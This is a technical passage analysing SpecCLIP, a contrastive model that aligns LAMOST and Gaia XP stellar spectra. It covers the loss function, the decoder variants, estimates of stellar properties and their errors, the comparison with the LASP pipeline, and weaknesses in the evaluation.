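Suppose a star's two embeddings have a similarity of 0.78, about the average for true pairs in the trained SpecCLIP, and every mismatched pair in the batch has a similarity of 0.50. In a batch of three, each of the two incorrect spectra has exp(−15.5 × 0.28) = 0.013 times the probability of the correct one. The loss is therefore log(1 + 2 × 0.013), or about 0.03. The table compares this with two other cases.

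| Batch size | Matched similarity | Mismatched similarity | Probability of the correct match | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 97% | 0.03 |
| 1,024 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 7% | 2.7 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 63% | 0.46 |

In a batch of 1,024, the embeddings are just as good but the loss is about a hundred times higher. Each of the 1,023 competitors is much less probable than the correct spectrum, but their probabilities add up to about 13 times that of the correct one. The model has almost nothing left to learn from this star in the small batch, but in the large batch it still has to separate the star much more clearly from the others. Zhao and colleagues used 1,024 pairs on each of eight GPUs and don't specify whether spectra on different GPUs competed with each other. If they did, the effective batch size was 8,192, and the loss in this example would be about 4.7.

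The loss depends only on differences in similarity. Similarities of 0.38 for a true pair and 0.10 for a mismatched pair would give the same loss as 0.78 and 0.50, so a lower loss doesn't always mean that true pairs have more similar embeddings.

In the third case, two look-alikes at a similarity of 0.70 raise the loss from 0.03 to 0.46. In a large batch, a single look-alike can add more to the loss than all the other mismatched stars combined. If one star in a batch of 1,024 has a similarity of 0.75 to the spectrum in question and the other 1,022 mismatched stars have a similarity of 0, the loss is about 0.49, and the look-alike causes 99 per cent of it. Training pushes each mismatched pair apart in proportion to the probability the model assigns to it (∂Lᵢ/∂sᵢⱼ = 15.5 pᵢⱼ), so nearly all the pushing is between the two similar stars.

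Pushing stars apart is useful if they really differ, for example in magnesium, because the model has to learn to detect the difference. But many stars in a large survey are alike in temperature, gravity and composition. The loss still pushes the Sun and a near-perfect solar twin apart, though the model may have only noise or minor details to separate them by. Any two similar stars have about a 0.14 per cent chance of landing in the same batch of 1,024 during one pass through the data, so the shuffling of the data determines which ones training pushes apart. Zhao and some of his co-authors later tested a method that never pushes stars apart.

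### What alignment can lose

Contrastive training rewards only the information that both spectra contain. A star's motion along the line of sight shifts the lines in a LAMOST spectrum, but Gaia's XP spectra are far too coarse to show the shift. If the LAMOST embedding includes the velocity, nothing in the Gaia embedding can match it, and the similarity of the pair falls. If a tenth of each embedding's squared length describes something that the other survey can't detect, the similarity can't exceed 0.9 even when everything else agrees perfectly. Dropping the velocity is the simplest way to raise the similarity, and LAMOST velocity estimates did get worse after plain contrastive training.

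Mutual information, written I, gives a more exact account. It measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let x be a star's spectrum from one survey, z the embedding that SpecCLIP computes from x, and y the same star's spectrum from the other survey. Then

I(z; x) = I(z; y) + I(z; x | y)

The left side is all the information the embedding retains about its own spectrum. On the right, I(z; y) is the part that the other survey's spectrum also contains, and I(z; x | y) is the part found only in x, such as the velocity.

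The contrastive loss gives a lower limit of log N − L_clip on the information that the two embeddings share. In the worked example with 1,024 stars, this is 6.93 − 2.66 = 4.27 in natural-logarithm units, or about 6.2 bits. With three stars, the limit can't exceed log 3, or 1.6 bits, however good the match. This is one reason models of this type use large batches, typically 512 to 4,096 according to Parker and colleagues. But a larger batch doesn't help increase I(z; x | y), because the contrastive loss doesn't reward it.

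*Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2022) examined this weakness through theory and experiments. It found that contrastive learning tends to produce embeddings that contain little beyond the shared information, and that these can lack information a later task needs. Its remedy is to increase the mutual information between each embedding and its own input. Zhao and colleagues adopted this remedy, using decoders.

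### Four decoders and the total loss

The full SpecCLIP model has four decoders, all MLPs. Two rebuild each survey's spectrum from its own embedding, and two predict it from the other survey's embedding. They train together with the projection networks, and the total loss is

L_total = L_clip + δ_recon w_recon L_recon + δ_pred w_pred L_pred

Each δ is 1 if a version of the model has that kind of decoder and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is a weight. L_recon adds the errors of the two rebuilt spectra and averages over the stars in the batch. L_pred does the same for the two predicted spectra. A spectrum's error is the sum of the absolute differences between the decoder's output and the true values.

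The reconstruction loss compares the rebuilt LAMOST spectrum with the same rescaled spectrum that the encoder works on. The rescaled spectrum doesn't show the overall depth of the lines, so this loss doesn't directly reward the LAMOST embedding for keeping that information. The other parts of the loss can still favour keeping it, because a star's metal content affects both the line depth and the Gaia spectrum.

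The decoders predict a star's spectrum in the other survey, a task similar to the caption prediction that Radford and colleagues had abandoned as inefficient. Prediction is more reasonable here because temperature, gravity, composition and dust largely determine a star's spectrum, whereas captions for the same picture vary widely. Training all the parts took about three hours on eight GPUs, roughly a seventh of the computing that the two encoders needed.

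### Why rebuilding a spectrum preserves information

Zhao and colleagues don't calculate the mutual information between a spectrum and its embedding. Instead they show that reducing the reconstruction error raises a lower limit on it. The argument has five steps:

1. By definition, I(z; x) = H(x) − H(x|z). H(x) is the uncertainty about a spectrum before seeing its embedding, and H(x|z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. H(x) depends only on the stars in the sample, so training can increase I(z; x) only by reducing H(x|z).
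2. H(x|z) is the average of −log p(x|z), where p(x|z) is the true probability of a spectrum given its embedding. Nobody can calculate this for spectra with hundreds of points, so the decoder supplies an approximation, q(x|z).
3. The average of log p(x|z) − log q(x|z) is a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative. H(x|z) is therefore at most the average of −log q(x|z).
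4. Let q be a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at the decoder's output x̂ and falls off exponentially on both sides over a width b. For a spectrum with n points, −log q(x|z) = (1/b) Σₖ |xₖ − x̂ₖ| + n log(2b).
5. Putting these together, I(z; x) ≥ H(x) − n log(2b) − (1/b) × (average of Σₖ |xₖ − x̂ₖ|).

If b stays fixed, only the last term changes, and it contains the reconstruction error. With b = 0.1, reducing the summed error by 0.5 raises the limit by 5 nats, or about 7 bits.

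A higher limit doesn't prove that the embedding has improved. If the decoder gets better at using the same embedding, the error falls and the limit rises, but the mutual information doesn't change. The information can also be useless, because recording a spectrum's noise in the embedding helps to rebuild the spectrum too. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some of what only one survey records is noise and may make later estimates worse.

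The same derivation works for the decoders that predict the other survey's spectrum, with y in place of x. Training those decoders raises a lower bound on I(z; y), the shared information that contrastive training already promotes. Only the reconstruction decoders directly encourage z to retain information specific to one survey's spectrum.

### Absolute or squared error

If q were a normal distribution instead of a Laplace distribution, step 4 would produce squared differences. Zhao and colleagues chose absolute differences partly because LAMOST spectra sometimes contain bad pixels that the survey's software has failed to flag, and squaring exaggerates their errors. For example, if one bad pixel has an error of 10 and a hundred ordinary points have errors of 0.1 each, the bad pixel contributes 10 to the total absolute error, and the ordinary points together also contribute 10. If the errors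 are squared, the bad pixel contributes 100 and the ordinary points together contribute 1, so training would mostly fit the decoder to a defect.

The second reason is that absolute error preserves sharp lines better. Squared error is smallest when the decoder predicts the mean of the possible values, and absolute error is smallest at the median. If seven of ten stars with nearly the same embedding have a line that reaches down to 0.6, and the other three have no line and a value of 1.0, the mean is 0.72, a shallow line that none of the ten stars has, while the median is 0.6. Absolute error also gives small errors more influence than squared error does, which should help with the shallow lines of metal-poor stars.

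The median has a drawback for unusual stars. If only three of the ten had the line, the decoder would leave it out completely. Zhao and colleagues don't report training a version with squared error, so their preference is based on this theoretical argument, not a comparison.

### The five versions

Zhao and colleagues trained five versions of SpecCLIP to find out what each part contributes. They named the simplest one CLIP, after the original image-and-text model.

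| Version | Rebuilds each spectrum | Predicts the other survey's | Numbers used for matching | Weights in the released file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | no | no | 768 | 100 million |
| CLIP-r | yes | no | 768 | not released |
| CLIP-p | no | yes | 768 | not released |
| CLIP-pr | yes | yes | 768 | 168 million |
| CLIP-split | yes | yes | 512 of 768 | 126 million |

In CLIP-pr, the same 768 numbers must both match the other survey's embedding and keep details that only one survey records. CLIP-split uses separate numbers for these two purposes. For each survey, one projection network produces 512 shared numbers and another produces 256 survey-specific ones. The contrastive loss and the decoders that predict the other survey's spectrum use only the shared numbers, while the reconstruction decoders use all 768. A LAMOST embedding can thus keep a star's velocity in its 256 specific numbers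 without becoming less similar to the Gaia embedding. The size of the specific part is 128 in one passage of the preprint, but 256 in its appendix and in the 2026 follow-up.

The two parts are named for what they are trained to contain, but the loss does not penalise the 256 specific numbers for repeating information in the 512 shared ones, so the separation may be incomplete. It is also unclear whether CLIP-r has separate projection networks. Zhao and colleagues present these networks as the distinguishing feature of CLIP-split, but their description of the reconstruction loss implies that CLIP-r has them too. If it does, CLIP-r differs from CLIP by more than a pair of decoders.

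Every version with decoders set w_recon and w_pred to 1, and Zhao and colleagues never tuned these weights. Even with equal weights, one loss term can dominate. Their formula sums the error over every point in a spectrum, so an average error of 0.3 per point in a LAMOST spectrum adds up to about 440 over 1,462 points, far more than a contrastive loss of 2 or 3. If the code averages instead, the same error counts as only 0.3, and the contrastive loss dominates. The versions with reconstruction decoders were slightly more accurate overall at estimating stellar properties, but this result is for a single setting of the weights. Zhao and colleagues suggest that adjusting the reconstruction weight could bring larger gains, though tuning it for one task might make the model less useful for others.

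The files that Zhao and colleagues released are not ideal for repeating the comparison. Judging by the file names, the released CLIP uses the transformer for Gaia spectra, while CLIP-pr and CLIP-split use the autoencoder, so comparing CLIP with the other two also means comparing two different Gaia encoders.

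## Estimating a star's properties

To turn an embedding into estimates of a star's properties, Zhao and colleagues trained a separate small network for each one:

1. They collected stars with both a usable spectrum and a label, about 100,000 for most properties.
2. They thinned out the commonest kinds of star so that the sample covered the range of the property more evenly.
3. They used 81 per cent of the stars for training, 9 per cent for validation and 10 per cent for testing. For iron abundance with LAMOST, that is about 81,100, 9,000 and 10,000 stars.
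4. They trained the small network to turn each star's embedding into its label, and stopped once the error on the validation stars had not improved for 10 passes through the data.

Each estimate uses a single spectrum, from either LAMOST or Gaia, so any benefit from aligning the two surveys' embeddings has to come from what the model learned in training.

The second step matters because most stars in a large survey have an iron abundance close to the Sun's. A network trained on such a sample could do poorly on the rare metal-poor stars and still have a small average error. For surface gravity, Zhao and colleagues therefore divided the range into 750 intervals and took at most 350 stars from each. For element abundances, they spread the sample over a fine grid of magnesium against iron.

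Two of the SpecCLIP paper's methods for selecting stars don't match the samples it describes. For temperature, it reports about 100,000 stars from a 100 × 100 grid with up to four stars per cell, but such a grid can hold only 40,000. For velocity, it describes a nearly uniform sample between −800 and 800 km/s, with up to 1,600 stars in each 2 km/s interval. That limit is so high that 63 of the 800 intervals could hold the whole sample, so very fast stars may still be rare in it.

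The test stars come from the same balanced samples, which have a larger share of unusual stars than the survey itself. The errors below may therefore be larger than those for a typical LAMOST star.

### Where the labels come from

| Property | Source of the labels | Labelled LAMOST stars |
|---|---|---|
| [Fe/H] | APOGEE above −2, catalogues of metal-poor stars below | 100,118 |
| Temperature | LAMOST's own catalogue | about 100,000 |
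| log g | Kepler where available, otherwise APOGEE | 100,000 |
| [α/Fe] and 11 single elements | APOGEE | 85,400 |
| Radial velocity | APOGEE | 100,299 |
| Reddening | comparison of similar stars, using LAMOST's catalogue | 86,000 |
| Mass, radius and age | stellar oscillations measured by Kepler | 3,029 |

The Gaia networks use similar sources, with 113,218 stars for iron. Every network learns the errors in its labels along with the real pattern. APOGEE's abundances, for example, are less reliable for cool stars, so in their 2026 follow-up Zhao and colleagues left stars below 4,500 kelvin out of the retraining set.

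The temperature labels come from LASP, the official LAMOST pipeline, so an error of 130 kelvin measures how closely SpecCLIP reproduces LASP's results. If LASP overestimates the temperature of some type of giant star by 100 kelvin, a model that matched the labels perfectly would make the same error. The reddening labels also depend on the LASP catalogue. They are calculated by comparing the colour of a star behind dust with that of a similar star behind little dust, and the catalogue is used to decide which stars are similar. If the catalogue temperature of the dusty star is too high, the comparison star will be too blue and the calculated reddening too large.

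For stars with [Fe/H] below −2, Zhao and colleagues took the iron labels from different sources: the PASTEL and SAGA compilations of published measurements, a set of LAMOST stars observed again with the Subaru telescope in Hawaii, and a list of ultra metal-poor stars. These catalogues extend the labels to about −4, but different teams made the measurements with different methods, so the scales may not match exactly. No comparable supplement exists for [α/Fe]. *JEPA for astronomy*, which reuses the 113,218 labelled Gaia stars, reports only 143 with [Fe/H] below −2 and a valid [α/Fe], so an [α/Fe] estimate for a very metal-poor star is close to extrapolation.

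Mass and age labels come from the Kepler space telescope, which recorded tiny regular changes in stars' brightness caused by sound waves inside them. Two frequencies summarise the pattern: Δν, the spacing between successive oscillations, and ν_max, the frequency at which they are strongest. Astronomers commonly relate them to mass through

M/M☉ = (ν_max/ν_max,☉)³ × (Δν/Δν☉)⁻⁴ × (T/T☉)^1.5

where M is the star's mass, T its temperature and ☉ marks the Sun's values. The fourth power makes the result sensitive: an error of 2 per cent in Δν changes the mass by about 8 per cent. A red giant's age depends roughly on the inverse cube of its mass, so the age changes by about a quarter. Red giants make up 2,718 of the 3,029 stars, which leaves only 311 dwarfs and slightly evolved stars from which to learn the ages of stars like the Sun.

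### A single value or a distribution

Most of the small networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which give one number per star. They are trained to minimise the mean squared error, which is lowest when the output is the average of the plausible values, weighted by probability. Suppose a blurred Gaia spectrum has a 60 per cent chance of coming from a dwarf with log g = 4.5 and a 40 per cent chance of coming from a giant with log g = 2.5. The output that minimises the expected error is 3.7, which is wrong for both stars.

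Simulation-based inference instead gives a probability distribution for the property, called the posterior. Despite the name, Zhao and colleagues trained it on real stars with labels. The method starts with a random number z from a standard normal distribution and learns a function f that turns z into a value θ of the property, in a way that depends on the embedding x. The probability density of θ is then

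q(θ|x) = p(z) / |dθ/dz|, with θ = f(z; x)

where p(z) is the density of the normal distribution. Dividing by the slope is necessary because stretching a range of z over a wider range of θ spreads the same probability more thinly.

They used two forms of f. The masked autoregressive flow (MAF) shifts and stretches z:

θ = μ(x) + s(x) z

If a network calculates μ = −0.50 and s = 0.06 for a star's [Fe/H], there is a 68 per cent chance that the value lies between −0.56 and −0.44. For a single property, this form always produces a normal distribution, no matter how many steps are applied. If MAF estimates several properties together, the μ and s of each can depend on the properties before it, so the result can show, for example, that a higher temperature would also mean a higher iron abundance. The neural spline flow (NSF) replaces the straight line with a flexible curve, so it can produce distributions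 that are lopsided or that have two peaks, as the dwarf-or-giant case requires.

With the more flexible NSF, iron estimates from the aligned embeddings got worse for abundances below about −2, and the model underestimated the speeds of the fastest stars. Both problems disappeared with MAF.

To compare simulation-based inference with MLPs, Zhao and colleagues took the median of each posterior as the estimate. A median is less sensitive to unlikely extremes than a mean, which helps explain why simulation-based inference often had a smaller typical error (σ) while MLPs often had a better R². For example, σ for temperatures from LAMOST spectra without any encoder was 226 kelvin with an MLP and 77 kelvin with NSF. Encoding and alignment together reduced the MLP's error only to about 130 kelvin, so the choice of estimator mattered more for temperature than SpecCLIP's embeddings did.

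A posterior is useful only if its width is realistic. To check this, Zhao and colleagues drew many values from each star's posterior and calculated the fraction that fell below the star's label. If the posteriors are realistic, these fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the label falls in the lowest tenth of the posterior for a tenth of the stars. If the posteriors are too narrow, too many fractions fall near 0 or 1. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the fractions and an even one. Zhao and colleagues accepted a model if its p-value was at least 0.05, meaning that realistic posteriors would produce a gap that large or larger by chance at least 5 per cent of the time.

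This test is fairly lenient. It used 200 cases, for which the largest acceptable gap is about 0.096. If every posterior were a fifth too narrow, the expected gap would be only about 0.054, so the model would usually pass.

In a joint estimate of 12 abundances from LAMOST embeddings, the stated uncertainties for titanium and calcium failed tests of whether they were realistic. This doesn't show that the central values are wrong. The failures could be due to chance, because two or more of the 12 tests would fail about 12 per cent of the time even if all the posteriors were realistic and the tests were independent. Zhao and colleagues accept that the model needs more tuning before anyone relies on it for several elements at once.

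MAF did worse on Gaia temperatures, failing in all five training runs for six of the seven kinds of input, while NSF passed for every kind. A normal distribution may be the wrong shape here, because a hot star behind dust can resemble a cooler one without dust.

### What the encoders and the alignment add

The table gives σ and R² for four kinds of input: the spectrum itself, the embedding from the single-survey encoder, the embedding after contrastive training alone (CLIP), and the embedding from the version with all four decoders (CLIP-pr). Ages come from simulation-based inference, and the other properties come from MLPs.

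| | Spectrum | Encoder | CLIP | CLIP-pr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LAMOST** | | | | |
| [Fe/H] (dex) | 0.070 / −0.88 | 0.066 / 0.94 | 0.058 / 0.95 | 0.057 / 0.95 |
| Temperature (K) | 226 / 0.86 | 147 / 0.99 | 131 / 0.99 | 128 / 0.99 |
| log g | 0.101 / 0.96 | 0.091 / 0.98 | 0.086 / 0.98 | 0.085 / 0.98 |
| [α/Fe] (dex) | 0.023 / 0.87 | 0.021 / 0.91 | 0.020 / 0.91 | 0.020 / 0.92 |
| Chromium, [Cr/Fe] (dex) | 0.081 / 0.18 | 0.076 / 0.23 | 0.074 / 0.24 | 0.075 / 0.24 |
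| Age (billion years) | 1.57 / 0.66 | 1.49 / 0.68 | 1.40 / 0.72 | 1.35 / 0.75 |
| Reddening (mag) | 0.075 / −36.9 | 0.076 / 0.71 | 0.070 / 0.74 | 0.069 / 0.74 |
| **Gaia XP** | | | | |
| [Fe/H] (dex) | 0.469 / −0.39 | 0.126 / 0.88 | 0.111 / 0.90 | 0.112 / 0.90 |
| Temperature (K) | 220 / 0.97 | 199 / 0.97 | 173 / 0.97 | 172 / 0.97 |
| log g | 0.757 / 0.58 | 0.206 / 0.95 | 0.175 / 0.96 | 0.171 / 0.96 |
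| [α/Fe] (dex) | 0.103 / −0.05 | 0.056 / 0.74 | 0.049 / 0.77 | 0.049 / 0.77 |
| Reddening (mag) | 0.077 / 0.73 | 0.036 / 0.92 | 0.036 / 0.93 | 0.035 / 0.93 |

CLIP-split did best on two of the main LAMOST properties, with a σ of 0.056 for [Fe/H] and 0.079 for log g.

For LAMOST, the encoder mainly prevents very large errors in iron and reddening. With the encoder, the typical error in [Fe/H] fell only from 0.070 to 0.066, but R² rose from −0.88 to 0.94. Without an encoder, the squared errors in reddening were about 38 times those from guessing the mean, although σ was no worse. Alignment then reduced the typical error in iron and temperature by about another 10%.

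For Gaia, most of the improvement comes from the encoder, before alignment. The encoder accounts for 96 per cent of the total reduction in error from the unprocessed spectrum to CLIP for iron, 95 per cent for log g and 87 per cent for [α/Fe]. For temperature, however, more than half of the reduction comes from alignment. The encoder's share is large partly because an MLP does badly with unprocessed XP spectra, since simulation-based inference was nearly as accurate for log g without the encoder. The step from encoder to CLIP is a fairer measure of SpecCLIP's cross-survey training, and it reduced the errors in iron, temperature, log g and [α/Fe] by 12 to 15 per cent.

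According to *JEPA for astronomy*, Gaia's XP spectra already contain information on iron and [α/Fe], and alignment with LAMOST makes it accessible to a simple network. Alignment can't restore detail that a Gaia spectrum lacks. The aligned versions also have extra layers and extra training on hundreds of thousands of pairs of spectra. Zhao and colleagues don't report a control that gives the encoder these additions without alignment, so part of the gain could come from the extra layers and training.

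The decoders add very little to these estimates. Adding all four changed the iron error from 0.058 to 0.057 for LAMOST and from 0.111 to 0.112 for Gaia. Zhao and colleagues note that CLIP-pr had the best σ or R² in 29 cases, against 19 for plain CLIP, but this count includes ties and treats a difference in the third decimal place as a win. When they repeated the alignment with the Gaia transformer in place of the autoencoder, CLIP-split's iron error for LAMOST changed from 0.056 to 0.058, which is as large as the differences between the five versions. The small gains from reconstruction are consistent in direction, which is some evidence that it helps, but few astronomers would notice the difference in practice.

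Simulation-based inference also narrows the gap between spectra and embeddings for LAMOST. With NSF, the temperature error was 77 kelvin from the spectra and 82 kelvin from the CLIP-split embeddings. With MAF, the error in log g was 0.063 from the spectra and 0.064 from the embeddings. The embeddings still had a higher R² in both cases, so they mostly help with the difficult stars.

The small σ for chromium can mislead. At 0.075 dex, it is lower than Gaia's 0.11 for iron, but R² is only about 0.24, so the estimates explain about a quarter of the variation between stars. [Cr/Fe] varies so little that guessing the average for every star would give an error not far above 0.08 dex. Errors in APOGEE's own chromium values may also limit R². The magnesium estimates are far more informative at this resolution, with an R² of about 0.88.

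The age results come from about 300 test stars, so σ itself is uncertain by roughly 4 per cent, about as much as the aligned versions differ from one another. R² is even less stable. For ν_max it was 0.68 from the spectra, 0.33 from the encoder, 0.17 from CLIP and 0.61 from CLIP-pr, although σ hardly changed, which suggests that a few stars determine R². Zhao and colleagues see no clear differences between the models for the oscillation properties. An age error of 1.35 billion years is small enough to separate old populations of giants from young ones, but it is large for a star that is two billion years old.

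### Why alignment harms velocity estimates

Alignment most clearly worsens the LAMOST estimates for radial velocity, a star's speed towards or away from Earth. The table gives σ in km/s.

| Input | MLP | Simulation-based inference (MAF) |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | 6.07 | 4.57 |
| Encoder | 5.35 | 4.65 |
| CLIP | 6.78 | 5.77 |
| CLIP-p (predicts the other survey's spectrum) | 6.75 | 5.79 |
| CLIP-r (rebuilds its own spectrum) | 6.16 | 5.24 |
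| CLIP-pr (does both) | 6.24 | 5.27 |
| CLIP-split | 5.29 | 4.58 |

The first reason Zhao and colleagues give is that the velocity information is in the positions of LAMOST's spectral lines. The second is that the two telescopes observed each star at different times, so the velocity of a star with a companion may have changed in between. The second reason can't matter much, because even a velocity of 800 km/s shifts the magnesium lines near 517 nm by only 1.4 nm, less than the spacing between XP points.

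The results fit the simpler explanation that contrastive training discards information that has no match in the Gaia spectra. Predicting the Gaia spectrum doesn't help, because it can be done without the velocity. Rebuilding the LAMOST spectrum recovers nearly half of the lost accuracy, because the velocity is needed to put every line in the right place. Only CLIP-split, whose 256 survey-specific numbers don't have to match Gaia's, brings the error back to the encoder's level. CLIP-r behaves like CLIP-pr here, which suggests that it lacks CLIP-split's separate projection networks.

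SpecCLIP's training offers no benefit for estimating velocity alone, since simulation-based inference did just as well with the LAMOST spectrum itself, at 4.57 km/s. The advantage of CLIP-split is that the same embedding can be used to estimate velocity, iron and gravity.

### Comparison with the official pipeline

*Scalable Stellar Parameter Inference Using Python-based LASP* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how LASP fits a model spectrum to an observed one. The program generates the model from the ELODIE library for a trial temperature, gravity and iron abundance. It blurs the model to LAMOST's resolution, shifts it to allow for velocity and multiplies it by a smooth curve to absorb the effects of dust and calibration errors. It then adjusts all the values until the model matches the observation as closely as possible. LASP does this for stars of types A, F, G and K, and separate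 programs use its results to estimate [α/Fe] and rotation. A-Li Luo and Xiao Kong, who co-wrote the SpecCLIP paper, also work on LASP.

Zhao and colleagues compared LASP with SpecCLIP using GALAH, an Australian telescope survey that provided none of the labels. For 49,905 stars in both surveys, the scatter in velocity was 4.22 km/s for LASP, 4.51 for the LAMOST encoder and 4.53 for CLIP-split. SpecCLIP was therefore slightly less precise than LASP, but its average offset from GALAH was much smaller.

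That smaller offset is little evidence of the method's quality, because SpecCLIP learned from APOGEE velocities and so learned to remove the average offset. LAMOST's velocities have a well-known offset from those of other surveys. *A comprehensive comparison between APOGEE and LAMOST* (2018) lists earlier estimates of 3.8 and 7.2 km/s. Anyone using the official catalogue can make much the same correction by adding a constant.

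The remaining scatter is harder to remove, and much of it comes from LAMOST's wavelength calibration. Zhang, Yuan and Tian (2026), in *A General Framework for Radial Velocity Calibration in Low-Resolution Spectroscopic Surveys*, measured velocities separately in eight parts of each spectrum. Velocities measured between 390 and 490 nm were typically about 10 km/s lower than those from the whole spectrum, while those between 490 and 580 nm were about the same. SpecCLIP's range of 400 to 560 nm includes parts of both. The errors also differ between LAMOST's 16 spectrographs and jump from year to year, and SpecCLIP's input doesn't include the spectrograph or the date.

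Zhang and colleagues corrected the velocities for each spectrograph and fibre using repeated observations, along with velocities from APOGEE and Gaia. For clean spectra, this reduced the scatter against APOGEE from about 3.6 to 2.0 km/s. These figures aren't directly comparable with SpecCLIP's because the samples differ, but better calibration evidently improves velocities more than changing the network does.

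SpecCLIP estimates iron abundance better than LASP does for metal-poor stars. Zhao and colleagues compared both with values from the DESI survey for 119,335 stars. LASP's values level off at about [Fe/H] = −2.5, while CLIP-split's continue to follow DESI's towards the comparison's lower limit of −3.8. An MLP trained on the same metal-poor labels without SpecCLIP's embeddings might also have avoided this levelling off, but the comparison doesn't include one.

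The overall scatter against DESI was nevertheless about the same for LASP and SpecCLIP. Few of the stars are metal-poor, and the calculation drops errors larger than 3σ. If σ is about 0.1 dex, a star at −3.5 that LASP lists at −2.5 has an error of 10σ, so the calculation excludes it, even though this is the kind of error that SpecCLIP corrects.

DESI's abundances are also an imperfect reference. They come from a template-fitting pipeline, and in the 2026 follow-up they agreed less well with APOGEE than did estimates from networks trained on APOGEE labels. That training gave the networks an advantage in the comparison, but part of the scatter between SpecCLIP and DESI must still come from DESI. In a comparison with GALAH using 33,411 stars, CLIP-split's iron estimates had a smaller offset and less scatter than LASP's.

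Zhao and colleagues also checked whether a star's motion affects its iron estimate. When they used the predicted velocities to shift each spectrum to its position for a star at rest, the iron estimates hardly changed. The network had apparently learned to handle small shifts, so users can skip this correction.

The researchers compared SpecCLIP's iron estimates from Gaia spectra with values from GALAH and from a catalogue based on Gaia's finer spectrometer. The scatter was below 0.08 dex for stars above [Fe/H] = −2 and below 0.18 dex for more metal-poor stars. The estimates followed the reference values down to at least [Fe/H] = −3.5, which makes it possible to search for extremely metal-poor stars. Unexpectedly, the 0.08 dex scatter is smaller than the 0.11 dex found on SpecCLIP's own test stars, even though a comparison with another survey should normally add that survey's errors. This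 is probably because the outside stars are easier to measure and the two calculations treat outliers differently. The 0.11 dex test result is the safer guide to the error for an unfamiliar star.

Neither approach is clearly faster. On one graphics processor, SpecCLIP takes about 1 millisecond to estimate a velocity with an MLP and about 5 with simulation-based inference. The original LASP needed 84 hours for 10 million spectra, but Liang and colleagues have reduced this to 7 hours on a newer graphics processor. That is about 2.5 milliseconds per spectrum to estimate velocity, temperature, gravity and iron together.

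### Weak points in the tests

The MLP results are averages over five training runs, but the simulation-based inference results come from a single run. Zhao and colleagues discarded the runs that failed the calibration test and reported the remaining one with the smallest σ. The best of five runs is typically a little more than one standard deviation better than the average, so the simulation-based inference results are somewhat optimistic. This selection affects all inputs similarly, so comparisons between spectra and embeddings remain reasonable when the differences are large. It also exaggerates the advantage of simulation-based inference over MLPs, but hardly enough to explain a drop from 226 to 77 kelvin.

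The plots, including the comparisons with GALAH and DESI, come from different networks than the tables. To use more labels, Zhao and colleagues trained those networks on the validation stars as well and used the test stars to decide when to stop training, so the test stars were no longer independent. This probably has little effect on the comparisons with GALAH and DESI, because choosing a stopping point lets a network memorise very little, and the reference values there come from other surveys.

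A more serious possibility is that some comparison stars were also training stars. GALAH supplied no labels, but a star that LAMOST, APOGEE and GALAH have all observed could be in both sets. The network would then have learned APOGEE's value for that spectrum, and the comparison would partly test whether APOGEE agrees with GALAH. The same could happen with DESI. Zhao and colleagues don't mention removing such stars or say how many there are, though repeating the comparison without them would be easy.

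None of these checks can rule out that the networks rely on indirect clues. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which features their networks use or exclude spurious correlations. They argue that good results on held-out stars suggest the model has learned real physics. But the held-out stars come from the same surveys and have the same correlations as the training stars, so a network that relied on those correlations would score just as well.

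SpecCLIP's LAMOST range contains no strong oxygen lines in ordinary cool stars, yet R² for [O/Fe] is 0.73. Some of this accuracy may come from oxygen's indirect effect on the spectrum, because oxygen locks up carbon in carbon monoxide and so weakens the bands of other carbon molecules. But oxygen and magnesium also tend to vary together, so a network could estimate one from the other, and it would then be wrong for stars in which they differ. Many stars in globular clusters have unusually little oxygen, and a test on these would show whether the network's estimates depend on oxygen's own effects or on elements that usually vary with it. Zhao and colleagues agree that the model needs specially designed test sets, and they suggest also investigating with sparse autoencoders, which find interpretable features inside a network.

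## Translating one kind of spectrum into the other and searching for similar stars

SpecCLIP can also use a star's spectrum from one survey to predict its spectrum in the other, and can find stars with similar spectra. Zhao and colleagues tested these two uses much less thoroughly than the estimates of stellar properties. They report one overall score for translation in each direction, and support the search only with examples.

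### How translation works

To predict a Gaia spectrum from a LAMOST spectrum, the program takes these steps:

1. It removes the continuum and passes the 1,462 normalised values through the LAMOST encoder.
2. The LAMOST projection network turns the encoder's output into one embedding of 768 numbers, in the space that the two surveys share.
3. A decoder passes the embedding through layers of 3,072, 1,536 and 768 numbers and outputs 343 values, one for each point of a Gaia XP spectrum.

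The output values are relative to the star's brightness at 550 nm, so anyone who needs the actual brightness has to multiply them by a measured value.

To translate a Gaia spectrum into a LAMOST one, the Gaia encoder and projection network turn 343 Gaia values into an embedding, and a second decoder turns the embedding into 1,462 LAMOST values. This decoder has 25.8 million weights, three times as many as the decoder for the opposite direction, partly because its output is over four times as long. The predicted spectrum covers only 400 to 560 nm and shows spectral lines without a continuum.

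### Scores for translation and similarity

Zhao and colleagues scored the translations on 50,000 pairs of spectra held out of the alignment training. The encoders may have trained on some of these spectra earlier, because they had their own training samples. The translation score is the mean squared difference between the predicted and measured spectra, with weights that depend on the measurement errors. The last column gives the average similarity between each star's two embeddings.

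| Version | Error, Gaia to LAMOST | Error, LAMOST to Gaia | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | no decoder | no decoder | 0.783 |
| CLIP-r | no decoder | no decoder | 0.778 |
| CLIP-p | 0.3932 | 0.00320 | 0.782 |
| CLIP-pr | 0.3934 | 0.00315 | 0.778 |
| CLIP-split | 0.3929 | 0.00348 | 0.785 |

The error in translating Gaia spectra into LAMOST spectra is more than a hundred times the error in the other direction. This doesn't show that the first translation is less accurate, because the two kinds of spectrum have different scales and different noise. Zhao and colleagues also caution that the error weights are not strictly comparable.

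The paper describes the weighting only in outline, so the units of the scores are uncertain. If they were in units of the measurement error, even a perfect model would score about 1, because no model can predict the random noise in a measured spectrum. Both scores are well below 1, so they are probably in the units of the spectra. The square root of the Gaia score is then a typical error of about 0.057, or 6 per cent of the star's brightness at 550 nm. The square root of the LAMOST score is 0.63, which is implausibly large for a continuum-normalised spectrum, where most values are close to 1. That score was probably calculated on the rescaled spectra from training, which have a standard deviation of 1.

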